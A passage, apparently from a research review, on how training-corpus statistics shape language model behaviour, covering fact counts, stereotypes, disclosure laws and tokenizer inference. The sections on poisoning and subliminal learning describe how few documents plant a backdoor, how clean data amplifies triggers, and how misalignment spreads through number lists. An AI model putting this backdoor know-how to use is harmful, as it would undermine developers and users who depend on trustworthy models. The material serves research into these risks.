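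A model can know a fact even when its terms rarely appear together in the pretraining data. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, but the larger OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Its causality score for that relation was 44%, so it must have relied partly on something other than the simple formula.

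Measurements of a model can also be used to estimate counts in its corpus, though only roughly. Merullo and colleagues built a predictor of word counts from measurements of OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J. It estimated how often the object of a fact appeared in the corpus to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Its errors could be large. For Princess Diana, whose true count was 27,094, it estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when the subject was Prince Harry.

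### Word pairings and stereotypes

Merullo and colleagues left out associations such as the one between pilots and men, because "pilot" doesn't lead to "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". For stereotypes, researchers usually measure whether two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. The standard measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

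In an invented corpus of a million words, "nurse" appears 200 times, "she" 5,000 times and "he" 10,000 times. "She" appears near "nurse" 80 times and "he" 40 times, so the raw counts differ by a factor of two. But "he" is twice as common overall, so "nurse" is four times as strongly associated with "she" as with "he". The PMI with "nurse" is therefore higher for "she" by log₂ 4, or 2.

Yahia and colleagues calculated this kind of difference for the sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, counting words within 40 words of each other. For "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", for example, they compared how strongly "Italy" is associated with "lazy" and with "diligent". The one-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Pythia preferred the stereotyped sentence more often when word associations in their own corpus favoured it more, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency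 and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training, appeared within the first 2,000 steps, and held for most types of bias.

Stereotypes also formed early, with the sharpest rise in Olmo 2 coming in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. Post-training left the correlation largely intact. It changed the strength of individual biases a little, but not in a consistent direction: the preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in Olmo 2 and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

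This comparison is across sentences within one model, so it can't show that the pairings caused the preferences. In 2023, the developers of Pythia ran an experiment that comes closer to showing cause. They took copies of their models from late in training and trained them on the remaining text, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The copies showed less gender stereotyping. However, the replacement put "she" next to every occupation at once, so the experiment tested the overall frequency of gendered words more than any particular pairing. It also changed only the last part of the data, which often has an outsized effect.

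### When the order matches but the level doesn't

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared how occupations are paired with gendered terms in a corpus and in text written by models. They took up to 100,000 documents from the Dolma corpus for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female terms in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at about 85%. They then generated more than three million texts by having three versions of OLMo 7B continue or answer neutral, positive and negative prompts about each occupation.

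The base model's output correlated strongly with the corpus and underrepresented women slightly more than the corpus did. The two post-trained versions wrote about women more often, but their associations still followed occupational stereotypes. After post-training, the word pairings therefore still helped predict which occupations a model associates with women, but they predicted less accurately how often it writes about women. The comparison is imperfect because the base model received unfinished statements and the others questions.

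Real occupations are also segregated by gender, and most large corpora probably reflect that. A model's output might therefore match a corpus it never trained on almost as well as its own, as with political opinions. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), for example, reports that male terms outnumber female ones in both BabyLM, a small corpus for inexpensive research, and the training data of Google's BERT, and that the models trained on each lean male.

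Corpus counts can also misrepresent the people they describe. Cross-Care, a 2024 benchmark, counted how often diseases appear near words for demographic groups in the Pile. It found that models' associations between diseases and groups differed substantially from disease rates in the United States. People write about a disease and a group together for many reasons, such as news coverage or a research programme, so a count could predict a model's associations perfectly and still be misleading about how common the disease is in that group.

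### A clinical model that didn't follow the counts

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, reports a case in which word counts failed to predict a model's associations. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes. Soetan put descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from those notes and compared the probabilities of certain words with their probabilities under "White male". Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 went in the opposite direction from the word counts in the notes. For example, "refused" appears about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man.

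Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises inside the model rather than coming from the data, but the evidence for this is weak. If the counts were unrelated to the model's behaviour, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time. The result suggests that these counts are poor predictors, but not that the model reverses them.

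Soetan's counting method could explain the failure. The method grouped notes by the race listed in the patient's hospital record, but the text of a note may not mention race. ClinicalBERT learned only from the text, so it could not have connected "refused" with a patient's race unless the note indicated it. The model had also learned associations from general text before it trained on any hospital notes. A fairer test would count how often "refused" appears near "Black" or "White" in both the notes and BERT's original corpus.

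## When do corpora with similar statistics produce different models?

Two corpora can have almost the same aggregate statistics and produce models that behave differently. A few hundred documents can teach a behaviour without visibly changing any percentage, and the order of the text can also matter. But most of the clear examples come from deliberate manipulation or from training after the main pretraining run. The ordinary next-word predictions of models trained on different corpora develop in much the same way.

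### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models to find how many harmful documents it takes to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In their main test, the behaviour was writing gibberish. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. 250 harmful documents were enough to create the backdoor at every model size, but 100 were not.

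Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's. The share fell by a factor of about 22, but the backdoor didn't get weaker. According to the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, 250 documents had the least effect on the smallest model, where their share was highest.

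In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 250 such documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens, and a random sample would very probably miss them all.

A count of these documents would predict the backdoor well, but only if a researcher knew what to count. Counts also predicted how models store facts better than shares did. It is unclear how far the backdoor result generalises. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a second kind of backdoor, and Anthropic points out that the number of documents required might not stay constant for larger models or more complex behaviours.

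Broader preferences seem to depend more on the amount of text. Graf and colleagues added text that favoured one of two entities, then measured how often base models preferred that entity. A model with 65 million parameters preferred it 55.3% of the time without the added text, 58.3% when the text made up 0.001% of tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. The share of such text would be informative here, but only if it were reported to several decimal places. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to harmful text also varies with model size and during training, though it measures how well models predict clean text, not whether they learn a particular behaviour.

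### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A person who found a rare harmful document could usually see what was wrong with it, but in subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that has no apparent connection to that trait.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest. That copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

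Misalignment spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misbehave in general, then had it write numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls.

The two models usually have to start from the same parameters, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that the first model, the teacher, has moved from the shared starting point by a small step d. Its outputs then differ from those of the second model, the student, by roughly Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student learns to match those outputs by reducing the squared error, its own parameters move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between the two steps is

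d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any text, even lists of numbers, therefore can't move the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, and will almost always move it at least partly in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the argument no longer applies, and such students mostly didn't pick up the trait.

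Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) also observed it when they trained all of a model's parameters, although it disappeared with further training in most of those runs.

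Subliminal learning is probably a smaller problem for pretraining than for later stages. A base model starts from random parameters, and any models that wrote some of its web pages are unlikely to have started from the same ones. In midtraining and post-training, a developer may use text generated by a closely related model. In that case, the most useful statistic would be the share of text that came from each model, because statistics about the content could look normal.

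### Thresholds in the mixture

A small change in the data mixture can have a large effect on what a model learns, although developers who use mixing laws to choose domain shares assume the effect will be small. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's city of birth. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. At 40%, it recalled 80% of the facts.

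Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. Repeating a fact many times in training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns it.

Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a small model has to choose what to store. Storing a biography reduces the loss on biographies, and using the same capacity for general language reduces the loss on web text. To minimise the total loss, the model should store biographies only if

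share of biographies × gain on biographies > share of web text × gain on web text

If a unit of capacity is half as useful for web text as for biographies, the model should learn the biographies only once they make up a third of the data. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so its next unit of capacity might be only a tenth as useful for web text as for biographies, which would lower the threshold to about 9%.

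This is a problem for developers who choose a mixture by training tiny models, as the Olmo 3 team did. If the tiny model is below the threshold and the full-sized one is above it, the trials will show no benefit from data that the full-sized model could learn a lot from. Even with the same share and model size, the result can depend on how often each item is repeated. When Gu and colleagues used a random subset of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, models memorised significantly more of them. These experiments tested facts and a simple calculation, so they don't show that dispositions have similar thresholds.

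### The same text in a different order

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, compared models trained on the same text in different orders. They trained two copies of an early version of a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, each on 500 million tokens of web text and 500 million tokens of safety text, which discusses harmful requests and criticises unsafe answers. One copy got the safety text first and the other got it last. Both then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO, which made them refuse less often. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO on three sets of harmful requests.

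| Test | Safety text first | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest | 50.7 | 34.8 |

Every share, rate and count is the same for the two models, so only a statistic that records when the text appeared could distinguish them.

Testing the models before DPO might not have revealed such a difference either. In the main experiment, models that ended pretraining on safety text and those that ended on web text behaved almost identically after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then cut refusals by 24.0 points in the safety-text models and 32.2 points in the web-text models. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic, which is unrelated to safety, had a similar effect.

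The model trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the models' outputs were. The advantage in refusals shrank as the final stage became a smaller part of training. The same 500 million tokens preserved about 9 points of refusals after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, but only about half a point after 4 trillion. Developers of large models would probably need far more safety text to get the same result.

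Putting safety data last isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text and introduced rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals at different points. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models received this material starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With a generation method that steers away from text the model itself classifies as unsafe, starting at the beginning worked best. A later start also meant less safety data in total, so this experiment doesn't isolate timing as well as Lu and colleagues' does.

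The best share of code in a training mixture can also depend on when the model starts training on that mixture. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that a mixture with 80% code gave the best results on code when it was introduced early, but that a high share of code was harmful when introduced late.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of harmful data. They instructed a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

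They found the same pattern in settings that don't involve subliminal learning. In this table, "poisoned" examples are those associated with the unwanted behaviour, and the figures are for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

| Behaviour | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
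| Misaligned answers, after training on examples of reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading other handwritten digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger resolve the ambiguity. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model, in which the fraction of the trait that the trigger brings out is

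L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

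The researchers chose those constants for illustration, so the close match to the German experiment isn't independent evidence. The formula may still explain why Souly and colleagues found a near-constant number. As the amount of similar clean data grows, the last term in the denominator approaches zero and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. A pretraining corpus contains plenty of ordinary text to provide the contrast, so it may already be close to that limit.

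The share of poisoned data was a poor predictor of the backdoor's strength in these experiments. With 30,000 training examples, the German backdoor was strongest when 30% of them were poisoned and absent at both 0% and 100%. Hamidieh and colleagues' pairwise terms allow for some interaction between domains, but the interaction here is between particular examples within one kind of task. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and an image classifier, and didn't test pretraining. But they showed that someone who checks a dataset by training a model only on that dataset could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

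### What post-training keeps

Post-training can reduce the differences between base models without removing them. Tice and colleagues trained models on text about AI, and some of the differences between them remained after post-training. Graf and colleagues found that about 40% of the shift in preferences remained after supervised fine-tuning in their smallest model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

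Base models can also influence post-training, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The probabilities that the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma gave these words differed in the same way.

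Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both families on identical preference data. The gap narrowed early in training and then stabilised. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 or more pairs of answers, and even that many didn't close the gap between either family and reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original model, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs.

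Two developers could therefore use the same human preferences and end up rewarding different values. The study shows that the values came from the base models, but it can't trace them to the pretraining text, let alone to a particular corpus statistic, because Meta and Google haven't released the corpora and the models differ in other ways too.

### Where different corpora produce similar models

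Most of what a language model does is less sensitive to its corpus. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested more than 1,400 saved versions of models from different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters, used three different architectures, and were trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText. They all went through similar phases. Their predictions first matched the frequencies of single words most closely, then those of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones.

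Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variance in the log probabilities that the models assigned to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the words before it, and how similar its meaning is to its context. The researchers calculated the first two from each model's own training corpus. Corpus statistics can therefore predict a model's ordinary behaviour well.

This doesn't conflict with the other experiments, because they measure behaviour that hardly affects such an average. Michaelov and colleagues used ordinary sentences and excluded any that a classifier rated as likely to be toxic. A model that writes gibberish after a rare trigger, or names owls too often when asked about animals, could get almost the same result as one that doesn't. Models can also go through the same phases and learn to express different opinions, since the phases describe how models come to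 reflect their corpora, not what the corpora contain.

### Summaries from inside the model

Researchers can summarise text by running a model on it and averaging the model's internal activity, which may reflect patterns that a word count or a classifier misses. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To find the vector for a trait, they had a model answer questions while showing the trait and again while showing its opposite, then subtracted the average activity in the second set of answers from the average in the first.

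To summarise a fine-tuning dataset, they measured how far its answers lie along this direction compared with the model's own answers to the same prompts. The difference helped predict how much the trait would increase after fine-tuning. This is the best evidence that a summary could catch effects that surface statistics miss. For example, a text classifier may not distinguish code with subtle bugs from other code, but training on the buggy code can change a model's values.

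Efforts to predict how a model's whole ranking of values will change have been less conclusive. Forecasts based on internal activity usually did better than chance for open models such as Olmo 3. But many of the values rose and fell with the model's tendency to refuse requests, so a forecast could do well just by predicting whether refusals would increase. Some forecasts also got the direction wrong. In one preference dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what the model would have written, and training on them made it less safe.

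An average over the dataset would also give the wrong forecast for Clarke and colleagues' German experiment. The original model wrote the clean lists, so they should differ little from its own answers. Adding 100,000 of them to 5,000 poisoned lists would therefore cut the average difference by about 95%. This would lower the forecast, but the behaviour rose from 0% to 72%.

All these forecasts concern fine-tuning or preference data. Before pretraining, a developer has no trained model whose activity they could measure, but a model from very early in training might be enough. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found usable persona vectors in Olmo 3 after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Adding these early vectors to the activity of the finished assistant still made it express the traits more strongly. A developer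 could perhaps use such vectors to score the rest of the corpus before training on it, though the study didn't test this. Some traits would be harder to score this way. The vector for an evil persona reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

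## What do developers disclose, and what can outsiders infer from the model?

The largest developers disclose too little about their corpora for anyone to calculate most of the statistics discussed so far. European Union law now requires a public summary of the training data, but developers don't have to state the share of any language or kind of source. Outsiders can estimate some of these shares from text a model generates, or from its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. These estimates can be quite accurate, but they cover only a few statistics, and most of the estimates are hard to make for a commercial assistant.

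### Llama 2's tables

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 is a useful standard of comparison. It gives several figures about the pretraining corpus, though Meta did not release the corpus or name its sources.

English made up 89.7% of the data. Another 8.4% had no identified language, partly because it included computer code. German came next with 0.17%, and Chinese had 0.13%. Arabic is missing from the table, which lists every language that made up at least 0.005% of the data. That helps to explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues found that prompting the chat version in Arabic made its answers less like those of Egyptians.

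Meta also ran a toxicity classifier on the English text, and about 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher. It scored each line separately and averaged the results, which can hide short toxic passages. If 10 lines of a 100-line document score 0.95 and the rest score 0.02, the average is 0.11 and the document falls below the cutoff. Elazar and colleagues flagged a document if any part of it was toxic and got 5.75% for C4, so the two rates aren't comparable.

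Meta found that among documents with third-person pronouns for people, about 51% contained "he" or a related form and 28% contained "she" or a related form. These figures might help predict how often a base model writes about women, but not which occupations it associates with them.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers have to use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

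For text, developers tick one of three size bands, with boundaries at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's corpus, with about 6 trillion tokens, would be in the same band as one several thousand times smaller. Developers describe the languages in words, then report on public datasets, private datasets from other parties, pages they crawled themselves, user data, synthetic data and any other sources.

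How much developers must disclose depends on the source of the data. They must name every "large" public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3% of the total size of the public datasets used for that type of content, such as text or images. For licensed data, they only have to report that they have some and which types of content it includes. The Commission chose not to require "the exact mix and composition of data sources", in order to protect trade secrets.

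Outsiders can infer little about the mixture from disclosures under the 3% rule. If a developer names only one public text dataset, that dataset might account for nearly all the public text, or it might account for 4%, with the rest coming from 40 datasets of 2.4% each. Both cases comply with the rule. The disclosure also doesn't show how much text came from public datasets.

The most detailed requirement is that developers list the top 10% of web domains that they crawled or had someone crawl for them, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template also requires dataset names, but not proportions. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, is right about the proportions but writes that no dataset names are required and doesn't mention the list of domains.

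### What a complete list of web domains would add

Even if every developer published this list, it would leave out ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, the source of most of Olmo 3's training mix.

Developers also don't have to disclose how much text came from each web domain, so the required disclosures aren't enough to calculate a Herfindahl index. Suppose a developer crawls 100 web domains and lists ten, and the other 90 supply almost nothing. The same list would be published whether the ten supply equal amounts, which gives an index of 0.10, or one supplies 91% and the others 1% each, which gives 0.83.

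A list would show whether a developer had crawled particular state media outlets. It wouldn't show copies of their articles on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the state-coordinated text in Chinese.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers may be reluctant to publish because they all rely on essentially the same public data for the core of pretraining. If so, the lists would be similar and would do little to explain why models differ. That would fit Ceron and colleagues' finding that corpora with no datasets in common had nearly identical political stances. The lists could still help copyright holders, whose interests were one of the main reasons for the law.

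### Enforcement and grades

Models released since August 2, 2025 need a summary of their training data at release, and older ones have until August 2, 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this rule since August 2, 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher, according to the Commission's notice.

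Publication has picked up since then. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported just one summary from a Chinese developer. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including ones from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, also listed 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it couldn't find one. Some of the missing summaries may exist, because developers put them in obscure places. The lab found several of the earlier ones more or less by accident.

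It has graded 64 of the 80 so far. Here is a selection.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
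| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

All of OpenAI's graded summaries received the same two grades, and no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scores above a C+ on either. The open projects do much better, although they have far fewer staff.

In the grading method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), evaluators score a summary on up to 242 points, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1 before weighting. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade covers whether the people affected can find, understand and act on it.

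A high grade doesn't mean a reader can calculate anything about the corpus. Bria AI, which makes image generators, gets an A+ for usefulness on Bria 3.2. It reports using only licensed data, for which the template requires few details, and evaluators don't count points that don't apply. The evaluators also work mainly from the published document, so they can't check most of its claims against the training data.

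### GPT-6 Astra and Apertus 1.5

Developers' public summaries of their training data can vary widely in how much they disclose. Of two from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses much less than the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Apertus 1.5 models.

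| Statistic | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Domain mixture | Kinds of source, but no shares | No shares, but a reader could estimate them from the named datasets |
| Language shares | "Strong English coverage" | More than 1,000 languages, with shares that a reader could estimate |
| Toxicity rate | Not available | A reader could measure it after applying the published filters |
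| Political balance, text about AI | Not available | A reader could classify a sample |
| Concentration by web domain | Kinds of website, but no names | A reader could calculate it for the public datasets, but not for crawled pages |
| Counts of facts and word pairings | Not available | A reader could count them approximately |
| Order of the text | Not available | Not in the summary |
| Models that wrote synthetic text | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others | Not named |

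OpenAI names one public dataset that it used for text, Common Crawl, but doesn't specify which of the archive's many releases it used, so a researcher can't download the same pages. The template requires a list of web domains, but OpenAI describes categories such as "legal and government resources" instead. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled.

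The Swiss summary contains hardly any statistics either, but it is valuable because it names public datasets and links to the code that filtered them. A researcher with enough computing power could reconstruct most of the text and compute whatever statistics they wanted. The template doesn't require developers to use data that others can download, so a company that used private data could follow every instruction and still leave most of the table blank.

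Readers who know a dataset's name can also look up existing measurements of it. One of Apertus's main sources is FineWeb-2, part of the web collection in which Li, Haider and colleagues measured the share of state media in each language. Their figures probably need adjusting for Apertus, because its developers removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including pages from earlier years. Independent news outlets have been much more likely to block crawlers than state-controlled ones, so state-controlled outlets may well make up a larger share of the news in Apertus's training data than in FineWeb-2.

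The last row of the table is the only one where OpenAI discloses more. This row is relevant to subliminal learning, which usually requires both models to have started from the same parameters. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model, which makes subliminal learning less likely from the text of the three models it names. But OpenAI also used unnamed internal models, and it doesn't disclose how much text any of the named or unnamed models wrote.

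The Swiss summary has a more obvious gap, because the team ticked a box to report that it had used crawlers but gave no details about them. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the summary a C and a C+ in August, largely for that reason. The grades on the lab's main page have since risen to B+ and A+.

### California's law and the dispute over it

California has a similar law, AB 2013, but it provides no official form. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) describes the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers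 can give the number of data points as a range, and none of the topics requires them to disclose what share of the data comes from a given language or kind of source.

xAI sued to block the law, arguing that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on March 4, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so the law remains in force.

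The two sides disagree about how much a summary reveals. California argues that summaries help people compare systems and understand where their biases might come from. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. xAI's claim is hard to reconcile with Open Future's view that developers all use much the same data, unless the valuable differences lie outside the public web.

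Published summaries don't yet support California's argument. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes all the company's systems together, citing broad types of source and "trillions of tokens". Nobody could use it to compare two OpenAI models or explain why one is more biased than the other.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detail about a dataset's contents wouldn't be enough for accountability, because it wouldn't explain why developers chose them. For example, outsiders don't know how companies' crawlers decide which pages to collect. This is a fair point about accountability, but someone who only wants to predict a model's behaviour has less need for the reasons. They would still need to know how developers filtered the text. Yahia and colleagues found that filtering web pages for educational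 value changed one stereotype score far more than removing all of Reddit did.

### Reading a mixture from a tokenizer

Outsiders can sometimes recover figures that a developer hasn't published. One method uses the tokenizer, which many companies release so that customers can count tokens.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build one, software splits sample text into roughly single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbours, and merges that pair into a single token. It repeats this process many thousands of times. The finished tokenizer includes a list of the merges in order. Because each merge was the most common pair at that point, the order contains information about the text.

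In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase, Liu and colleagues inferred the mixture from this list. An invented tokenizer built from English and German text illustrates their method. The table shows how many times each pair occurs per 1,000 characters of each language, and x is the unknown share of English.

| Pair | English | German | In the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| en | 12 | 40 | 40 − 28x |
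| th | 30 | 2 | 2 + 28x |
| ch | 5 | 27 | 27 − 22x |
| ou | 11 | 1 | 1 + 10x |
| au | 2 | 12 | 12 − 10x |

Suppose the tokenizer merged these pairs in the order shown. Since "en" came before "th", 40 − 28x must be greater than 2 + 28x, so x is less than 68%. Since "th" came before "ch", x is more than 50%, and since "ou" came before "au", it is more than 55%. These five merges show that the text was between 55% and 68% English. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, which could narrow the range further.

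In this example, no merge uses up letters that a later pair needs, but usually some do. Once "th" is a single token, the word "the" no longer contains the pair "he". The researchers therefore applied each merge to their own samples of text before counting again. Their samples differed from the developers' data, so some comparisons contradicted others. They used linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, to find the shares that required the least total adjustment.

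The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known data mixtures, and it recovered the shares very accurately. It worked better for natural and programming languages than for English sources such as books and web pages, whose letter patterns are more alike. They estimated that 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the training data for GPT-3.5's and Claude's tokenizers was code.

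These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which can be very different from the pretraining corpus. Hayase and colleagues estimated that, for Llama 3, Meta had extended an existing tokenizer using data that was 48% multilingual. Meta reported in its Llama 3 paper that about 8% of the pretraining corpus was multilingual. The estimate could still be correct, because a developer may include extra text in a language so that the tokenizer handles it efficiently. Developers also reuse tokenizers, in which case the merges reveal nothing about the new corpus.

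The researcher also has to guess the right categories. If the developer used Dutch text and the researcher has no Dutch sample, the method will probably assign much of that text to German or English.

### Estimating a mixture from what a model writes

The text a model generates provides more direct evidence about its pretraining. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues' regression relied partly on passages that base models wrote from an empty prompt. For models whose developers had documented the share of web text, the correlation between the documented share and the share estimated from these passages was 0.916.

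That is high enough to rank models fairly well, but the estimates could still be far from the true shares. If the documented shares were 30%, 70% and 90% and the estimates were 10%, 50% and 70%, the correlation would be perfect even though every estimate was 20 points too low. The correlation may also depend on a few unusual corpora. Among the models Hamidieh and colleagues collected, web text made up about 30% of the training data for those trained on the Pile and at least 69% for the rest. If the models in Liu and colleagues' check were similar, a method that did little more than recognise the Pile could have achieved a high correlation.

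Two models trained on the same corpus can also write different amounts of web-like text. Text from late in training often has a greater effect, so a model might write more of the kind of text used in midtraining than its share of the corpus would suggest. Post-training is a bigger obstacle, because an assistant with no question to answer may greet the user instead of continuing a web page, and most companies don't offer access to their base models. The tokenizer method avoids this problem because post-training doesn't normally change the tokenizer's merges.

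Other methods recover narrower information. Waight and colleagues, for example, test for state-coordinated media by checking whether a model has memorised particular phrases. Merullo and colleagues' estimates of word counts might distinguish a common fact from a rare one, but they are much too imprecise to calculate a monofact rate, which depends on whether a fact appeared once or twice.

### Comparison models

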